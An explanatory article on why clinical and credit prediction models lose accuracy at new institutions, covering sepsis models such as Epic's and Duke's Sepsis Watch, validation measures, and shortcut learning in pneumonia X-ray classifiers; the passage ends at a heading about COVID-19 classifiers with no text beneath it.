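# When a model trained at one hospital or bank is deployed at another

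## What changes when a model moves to another institution?

A predictive model is a computer program that uses an institution's records about a person to estimate how likely some event is. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may be developing a complication, and banks use them to judge which credit applicants are likely to stop paying. Developers fit a model to past cases from a particular hospital or bank, or a group of them, called the source institution. The hospital or bank that then uses the model, called the receiving institution, is often a different one, with its own patients or borrowers, equipment and habits, and sometimes its own reasons for wanting a prediction.

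### From records to a decision

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a model called Sepsis Watch in November 2018. Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that can damage the organs and kill, and doctors want to catch it early. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Duke team put the model into use.

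The inputs came from the hospital's electronic records. Some were fixed when the patient arrived, such as age and existing illnesses. Others changed by the hour, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given. A few recorded what staff had done, such as giving antibiotics or measuring blood lactate, which doctors may do because they already suspect sepsis. The team had found in earlier work that such inputs improved the model's performance, but they also make the score depend on how Duke's staff work.

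The team then needed an outcome label, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. Medicine has no gold-standard definition of sepsis (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025, *Transforming sepsis management*), so Duke's clinicians had to choose one. They chose criteria that a computer can check against the record, in line with a measure that the US Medicare and Medicaid agency uses to track sepsis care. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its scores tend to be high for past patients who met the criteria and low for the rest.

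The model gives each patient a new score between 0 and 1 every hour. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the institution acts. The team at Duke based this choice partly on staffing. It considered both the number of alerts and how many would be correct, and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about every flagged patient, and patients go onto the treatment list only after the doctor has reviewed the case and agreed.

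A bank's scorecard is built in much the same way, with simpler arithmetic. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the steps in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), an examiners' manual chapter whose text dates from March 2007. The developer normally starts with at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. Statistical analysis picks out the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, such as past repayment, current debts or time at the present address. Applicants earn points based on these characteristics, and the bank refuses credit to those whose total score is below a cut-off. The outcome label is "bad", which for borrowers with sound credit histories usually includes a payment 90 days or more late. Rejected applicants never had a loan to repay, so the developer has to make assumptions about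 how they would have behaved.

### Why institutions use models trained elsewhere

Building a model is expensive. Duke staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, not counting time from students and trainees, and an earlier, much simpler model cost an estimated US$220,000. Sendak and colleagues expect hospitals without their own technical staff to face further costs.

An institution also needs enough past cases to build its own model. A small lender may not have 1,000 bad accounts to learn from. The FDIC notes that credit bureaus' scores can be useful when a bank lacks the volume or resources to build a model, though every competitor can buy the same scores. The industry calls a model built on many lenders' borrowers a generic scorecard, and one built on a single lender's borrowers a custom scorecard.

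Models also often come with software that the institution already has. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, of which roughly two-thirds used predictive models. Among those users, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic record system, 68% had models from other outside developers, and 55% had some of their own. (A hospital could name several sources.) In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US regulators describe banks' use of vendors' models as widespread and note that a vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. A bank can therefore know little about the borrowers whose data was used to build its model.

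### What can differ at the new site

First, the people are different. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, all recruiting the same kind of patient. The mean age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centres. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Lenders' customers vary at least as much, and the FDIC tells banks that lend to people with weak credit histories not to rely on models developed solely for borrowers with strong ones.

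Scanners and laboratory kits from different manufacturers have different specifications, so the same patient can produce different numbers. Record-keeping also differs, in ways that are easy to miss. One analysis cited in the 2023 paper covered 2,407 women whom 40 clinicians had examined at 19 hospitals. The share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted. Similarly, if a bank does not report a customer's credit limit, the scoring formula may substitute the customer's highest past balance. The customer then appears to be using most of the available credit, and the score drops.

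Staff practice affects a model through inputs like Duke's antibiotics and lactate. At a hospital that measures lactate in nearly every emergency patient, a lactate order is weak evidence that a doctor was worried.

Finally, the new institution may use the score for a different decision. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a cancer centre, it helps surgeons choose between an extensive and a conservative operation. Elsewhere, it helps doctors decide whether to refer the woman to a cancer centre, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). A false alarm has different consequences in each place, so the sensible threshold may differ too.

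### The basic measures

Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the outcome. Once an institution has set a threshold, three more proportions describe how the model sorts people:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the model leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

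Raising the threshold for a positive result lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the example of a blood-test measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men. At a low threshold, the test detected 98% of the significant cancers but correctly cleared 16% of the men without one. At a threshold nearly twice as high, it detected 72% and cleared 57%.

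AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are right. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would appear to have almost no risk.

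The second property, calibration, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 go on to have the event. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women whose data had not been used to develop it, the AUROC was a strong 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied.

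### Why one accuracy figure does not travel

Suppose a sepsis score has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and two hospitals install it with the same threshold. In the first, 10% of patients have sepsis. In the second, 2% do. For every 1,000 patients:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
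| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |
| All patients sorted correctly | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The general formula, which Monaghan and colleagues also give, is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The model is unchanged, but nearly half of the patients it flags at the first hospital have sepsis, compared with one in seven at the second. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this drop. It is slightly higher at the second hospital, because more of the patients there are healthy and the model gets most healthy patients right. A program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate there. Real institutions differ enough for this to matter. At the tumour centres above, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 74% where prevalence is 26% and 47% where it is 10%.

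The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed to isolate the effect of prevalence, but a real move may well change both, along with the AUROC. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on new data. About a third of that drop came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. The new data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar people, so the drop at an ordinary hospital may be smaller.

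### Testing and adapting a model

External validation means testing a model on data from an institution that did not supply its training data. Medical statisticians also apply the term to tests on later patients from the same hospital, but those tests provide little evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere. Even a test at another hospital measures performance at only one place and time. Researchers tested one model of death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, and overall there were only 65% as many deaths as it predicted. The variation between groups was more troubling than the average, because deaths in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

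This is why Van Calster and colleagues recommend local validation, a test on the receiving institution's own data, before a hospital starts to use a model. A single study can be both an external and a local validation. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke's model in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. Their study was an external validation for the model's developers and a local one for Summa.

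An institution can validate a model locally on old records or in a silent run, in which the model scores live cases but decision-makers do not see its output. Duke ran Sepsis Watch silently for three months before launch, even though the model's data came from the same hospital. A common rule of thumb is that validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases with the outcome, which at 2% prevalence means 5,000 to 10,000 patients. An institution that borrowed a model because it had too few cases to build one may also have too few to validate it.

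If a model does poorly in the test, the institution may still be able to use it. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, a study of COVID-19 screening with data from four NHS trusts (bodies that run public hospitals in the UK), compared three ways of adopting a ready-made model: using it unchanged, resetting its threshold with local data, and fine-tuning it, which means updating its parameters on local data. Recalibration is a smaller change than fine-tuning. It adjusts the model's probabilities to match local frequencies but keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot correct a poor ranking.

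### Different data and different goals

A statistical shift is a difference between institutions in the distribution of inputs, the distribution of outcomes, or the relation between inputs and outcomes. This happens, for example, when a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis adopts a sepsis score from one where 10% do. A goal mismatch is a difference between what the developers built the model to predict or optimise and what the receiving institution wants. For example, a bank might rely on the FICO score, the best-known American credit score, to find its most profitable new card customers, although the score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their debts within 24 months.

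Lenders can buy a separate kind of score for the bank's purpose, which ranks new accounts by the revenue expected in their first 12 months. The bank might not learn from a validation study that it needs one, because the FICO score could rank delinquencies very well among its own borrowers and still lead it to choose the wrong customers for that purpose.

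## What happened when hospitals adopted the same sepsis model?

Duke built Sepsis Watch for its own patients. Many other hospitals use a sepsis score that comes with their record software, and hundreds of them use the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems released it in 2018 and brought out a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give the company's count for August 2025: 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Several of Epic's customers have published tests of the model on their own patients.

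### The first version and Michigan's test

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. The program multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks of the training records. Epic trained it on records from three health systems and used about 405,000 patient encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) to develop and validate it. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, among them antibiotics. Every hospital received the same weights, and Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

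Epic labelled a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a doctor at the University of Michigan, objected to both choices. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the same illness may count as sepsis in one and not in another. A model trained on clinicians' interventions learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, but they sometimes miss it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports these objections and Epic's own AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

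In 2021 Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, whose records Epic had not used for training. They replaced the billing label with a stricter one, which required a patient either to meet national surveillance criteria for sepsis or to have a billing code backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. About 7% of the hospitalisations qualified. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of hospitalised patients, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%.

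Epic disputed the findings in a statement to Jercich, who reported it in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also pointed to 183 patients the model had flagged and clinicians might otherwise have missed.

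A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it already missed, and its AUROC would have stayed the same. A better argument for the model is that it flagged the 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. But it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in all, so staff would have had to look into about 38 for each of those patients.

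### Why version 1 did better at some hospitals

Two years earlier, the model had looked better in Colorado. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 8,206 hospitalisations at five UCHealth hospitals. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. With a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66%, a PPV of 44% and an AUROC of 0.73. UCHealth's existing score had an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 33%.

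Sepsis prevalence accounts for part of the gap between a PPV of 44% in Colorado and 12% in Michigan. The researchers found sepsis in 18% of the UCHealth hospitalisations, and their figures imply a specificity of about 81%. With Michigan's prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 20%, still above the 12% seen there. The definition of sepsis probably explains some of the remaining difference. Bennett and colleagues identified cases by billing codes, much as Epic had done in training. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues also used billing codes and found an AUROC of 0.83.

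The definition can't be the whole explanation. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background at four health systems, using the same definition at each, and the AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues that looked for the reasons. They compared nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people, and that the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Yet hospitals with many sepsis cases presumably have the most to gain from an early warning.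 Nine hospitals are too few to tell which of these characteristics matters most, especially as a large referral centre may well have all of them.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) at Northwell Health, a New York health system, pooled 22 studies of Epic's models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model had a mean AUROC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The mean was 0.70 for Epic's readmission model and 0.79 for its model for patients who deteriorate on the ward. The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, for the other models as well as the sepsis model.

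Epic responded that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair point for sepsis, because the search for studies ended in August 2025, before Wong and colleagues published their version 2 results.

### Scores that echo clinicians' suspicions

Bennett and colleagues also found that scores in Colorado reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, a possible sign that they already suspected sepsis. An alert that late may be of little use as a warning. UCHealth did not run the model in its emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

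Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from late scores like these. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each one they took the patient's highest score up to some point in the stay, and then they moved that point earlier:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
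|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent in the first row and does no better than guessing in the last. The last row also describes the usual situation, since in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered at least one of these treatments or tests before the patient met the criteria.

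One explanation is that the model relies on the orders themselves. If a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, the score rises and triggers an alert about something the doctor already suspected. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the study, suggests this in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Another is that less information is available early in a stay. The records of sepsis patients contained a median of 22 orders at the time of the first treatment or test, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria.

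To separate the effect of predicting earlier with less data from the effect of following clinicians, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but not current orders. When they moved the cut-off for predictions from the time patients met the sepsis criteria to the time of the first order, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop in Epic's model may therefore come from having to predict earlier with less data, and the rest is consistent with the model following clinicians. When the researchers grouped patients by the amount of data in their records, Epic's model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap narrowed as the data increased.

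A test order is an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, because doctors order some tests routinely. An alert could also still help a patient whose doctor has sent off a blood culture but not started treatment. Researchers also can't tell from old records which patients a doctor would have missed without the model. But the study explains how a score can rank patients well over a whole stay and still give their doctors little new information.

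A study in Houston found a similar problem with timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 encounters that began in two county emergency departments. When an alert at any time during the stay counted as a success, version 1 had a sensitivity of 41% and a PPV of 31%, but half of those successful alerts came after sepsis had begun. When the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, sensitivity fell to 15% and PPV to 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes. Doctors saw the alerts throughout the study, which may have affected the results because the definition of sepsis included the antibiotics and blood cultures that an alert might prompt.

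### The second version, fine-tuned at each site

Epic changed the method and the outcome label for version 2. The new model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its label is Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in organ function. A hospital can fine-tune the model on its own past patients. In Epic's own tests at three sites, the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86.

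Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large referral hospital, Emory in Georgia contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis at each site.

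| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
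| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. It had an advantage, though, because Epic had trained it, but not version 1, to predict sepsis as the researchers defined it.

The improvement also held up fairly well before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues, who studied Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England, also conclude that accuracy was not significantly lower before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, their AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, which fits that conclusion poorly.

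The sites still differed widely. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but Oregon had a higher PPV because sepsis was about three times as common there.

Fine-tuning adapts the model to how inputs relate to sepsis in a hospital's past records, but it does not change which patients come to the hospital, and some groups of patients are harder to rank than others. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that develops on the ward, which tends to be more complicated. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, but most cases at the two referral hospitals did not.

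Results from Mass General Brigham support this explanation. A single model trained on that system's own records predicted sepsis within the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so differences in training can't explain the gap. Dutta and colleagues point out that people in an emergency department range from barely ill to critically ill, whereas nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings.

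For the same reason, an overall AUROC can overstate a model's performance. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Emory and MetroHealth also had many short visits, with a median length of about five hours, so easy cases probably explain some of their lead over Michigan.

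Laboratory routine also affected how many sepsis cases the model could catch. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, compared with 54% at Emory. Fine-tuning the model cannot make a patient's score reliable before the blood count is available.

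All four systems had fine-tuned the model, so the study doesn't show how it would have performed without fine-tuning. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version in a silent run at three Boston-area hospitals, covering 31,951 hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four fine-tuned systems. Neither team ran both versions on the same patients, however, so these results don't establish whether fine-tuning makes a difference.

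### A model that kept its accuracy

Duke's Sepsis Watch is the main evidence that a sepsis model can perform well outside the hospital where it was developed. When Valan and colleagues tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 across four emergency departments. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that results for Sepsis Watch are generally better than those they report for version 2 of Epic's model.

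The comparison somewhat favours Duke's model, Sepsis Watch, because these models rank patients most easily in the emergency department. Sepsis Watch also uses antibiotics and lactate as inputs, so its predictions, like version 1's, may partly reflect clinicians' existing suspicions of sepsis. Even so, an AUROC above 0.9 at every site is hard to reconcile with the idea that sepsis models always fail outside the hospital where they were trained.

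A hospital can't assume that the next model will do as well. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of sepsis models, most of which used old records. One of its listed affiliations is AITRICS, a Korean company. The average AUROC was 0.91, but the researchers estimated that a similar model in a new setting could plausibly score anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. Summa's results are near the top of that range, and version 1's at Michigan are just below it.

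### How definitions and counting change the result

Published results differ partly because researchers measure accuracy in different ways. Dutta and colleagues scored the same 198,494 encounters using three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3 (which classified 2.9% of encounters as sepsis), 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality measure (1.2%), and 0.85 with the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2.0%).

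The choice of definition therefore changed the AUROC by 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.10 gap between Michigan and MetroHealth in the study by Wong and colleagues. PPV was highest with Sepsis-3 at every threshold, partly because more patients met that definition, although a different definition had the highest AUROC. A hospital that wants to improve its Medicare scores could reasonably judge the same model differently from one that wants to find Sepsis-3 cases.

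Version 2 produces a score every 15 minutes, or about 190 in a two-day stay, so researchers also have to decide what to count. For most of the figures above, they counted by encounter. They kept one score from each stay, usually the highest before sepsis began, and compared patients who developed sepsis with those who didn't. Researchers can instead count by prediction, treating every score as a separate forecast and checking whether sepsis began within a set time, such as the next four hours.

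If a patient is scored every 15 minutes and stays above the threshold for a full day before sepsis begins, that counts as one correct warning when results are counted by encounter. When they are counted by prediction with a four-hour limit, the last 16 scores are correct and the previous 80 are false alarms.

PPV is much lower when calculated by prediction than by encounter. At the thresholds in the table for version 2, Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 13% to 26% by encounter, but 2% to 4% by prediction with a four-hour limit. Depending on the site, there were 24 to 69 high scores for every one that sepsis followed within four hours, and 21 to 35 for every one that it followed within 12 hours.

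At the Boston hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 by encounter and 0.62 by prediction. There were about six false alerts for every true one when they counted by encounter, and 24 when they counted by prediction. They argue that counting by encounter is biased in the model's favour. For patients who developed sepsis, that method used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so it didn't count any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it used the highest score from the whole stay, but there was little time for a false alarm because the median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

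Tuttle and colleagues' figure of 0.62 is also well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found for individual predictions with a four-hour limit. Fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. The method probably does too, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. They also started two hours into the stay, after the period when alerts were most common.

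Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUROC by prediction dropped to 0.53. They suggest early false alarms were blocking later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

The better way to count depends on how the hospital uses the score. If it uses the score to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, the count by encounter is a reasonable guide to the workload. The count by prediction is much closer to what nurses experience when they get a new alert whenever the score is high.

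### Effects on patient care

None of these accuracy figures measures whether patients received better treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used version 1. One would expect this if the score mostly rose after doctors had already decided on treatment.

A randomised trial at MetroHealth, reported by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, had a better result. Emergency patients received either usual care or usual care plus an alert from Epic's model, and the alert also went to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for those with usual care alone. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of accuracy, because random assignment makes the two groups alike in other respects. But the trial tested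 the alert and the pharmacist together, at one hospital. Version 1 also seems to have been more accurate there than at Michigan, with an AUROC of 0.77 in a later study of MetroHealth's emergency department.

Cull and colleagues reported a larger benefit. After their hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower. Dutta and colleagues are rightly sceptical of this result. Cull's study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If the alert led staff to look harder for sepsis, they may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would have lowered the death rate even if no patient had received better care.

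A vendor's sepsis model for children was less accurate at two emergency departments than the vendor had reported, but children with sepsis received treatment sooner after its introduction. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers 268,102 visits before the introduction and 331,061 after it. When the model flagged a child, a nurse saw an alert and clinicians met to discuss the case. Children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner than before and their first antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although the difference for antibiotics had borderline statistical significance.

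The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a drop that could easily be due to chance. The meetings may have sped up treatment as much as the model did. As in the study by Cull and colleagues, staff found more sepsis after the change (0.34% of visits, up from 0.28%), so the two groups of children may not have been equally ill.

The number of staff available to respond can matter as much as the model's accuracy. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) uses Epic sepsis scores from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, which were considering whether to base alerts on them. It found that a model with a higher AUROC can produce a worse result for the hospital as a whole when staff have time to respond to only some of the alerts. This can happen because AUROC reflects the ranking of all patients, including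 the many whom staff would never have time to check, while a busy team depends on the model being right about the few at the top of the list.

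## Why do imaging classifiers lose accuracy at a new hospital?

Many imaging classifiers keep their accuracy at a new hospital no better than sepsis scores do. This may be surprising, because sepsis scores depend heavily on what staff order and record, whereas an imaging classifier works from the pixels of an X-ray or a tissue slide, and pneumonia affects the lungs in the same way in New York and Indiana.

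*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms and compared each algorithm's accuracy on the developers' own test data with its accuracy on outside data. Accuracy was lower on the outside data for 70 of the 86 algorithms. It fell by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 49% of the 86 and by at least 0.10 for 24%. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, accuracy changed little for 47% of the algorithms and improved by 0.05 or more for about 5%.

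The outside datasets were usually smaller, so chance probably explains some of these changes. Publication bias may also affect the review by Yu and colleagues. If researchers are less likely to publish a test that went badly, the typical drop is larger than the published figures.

The review found no study characteristic that explained why some algorithms lost more accuracy than others. However, many experiments on individual classifiers point to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it.

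### How a network learns to recognise the hospital

A neural network learns from labelled images without being told which part of each image matters. Suppose the images come from two hospitals, one with a lot of pneumonia and one with very little, and technicians at the first place a distinctive metal marker in the corner of the picture. The marker predicts pneumonia because it predicts the hospital, and it is much easier to detect than a faint shadow in the lung, so the network can reduce its errors by using the marker.

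Developers usually test a network on images that they held back from training. If those images come from the same two hospitals as the training images, the marker still predicts pneumonia and the network's test accuracy looks excellent. At a third hospital, the marker is missing or unrelated to pneumonia, and the network loses any accuracy it gained by relying on the marker.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that this happens with real X-rays. They used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, with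 these AUROCs on new images:

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both combined | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. Most of the combined score can be achieved without looking at the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked the combined images only by which hospital they came from, they got an AUROC of 0.861.

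Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases, and the NIH supplied about eight in ten of the images without pneumonia. If one picks an image of each kind at random, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH in about 73% of pairs, and ranking by hospital puts these pairs in the right order. In nearly all the remaining pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so ranking by hospital does no better than chance.

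To use this shortcut, a network must be able to tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do only that, and it identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal markers helped, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression may have left traces across the whole image.

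A network trained at a single hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was present in 41% of ward images and 33% of emergency department images, so the make of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

To test whether the pneumonia classifier relied on recognising the hospital, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the NIH and Mount Sinai. Overall prevalence was always 5%. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The unequal split made the classifier look much better in the developers'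 own test and probably made it worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each AUROC there is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction.

Shortcuts may not explain every drop in the first table. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two. As with the definitions of sepsis, this difference in labeling alone can change the measured accuracy.

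### How researchers exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

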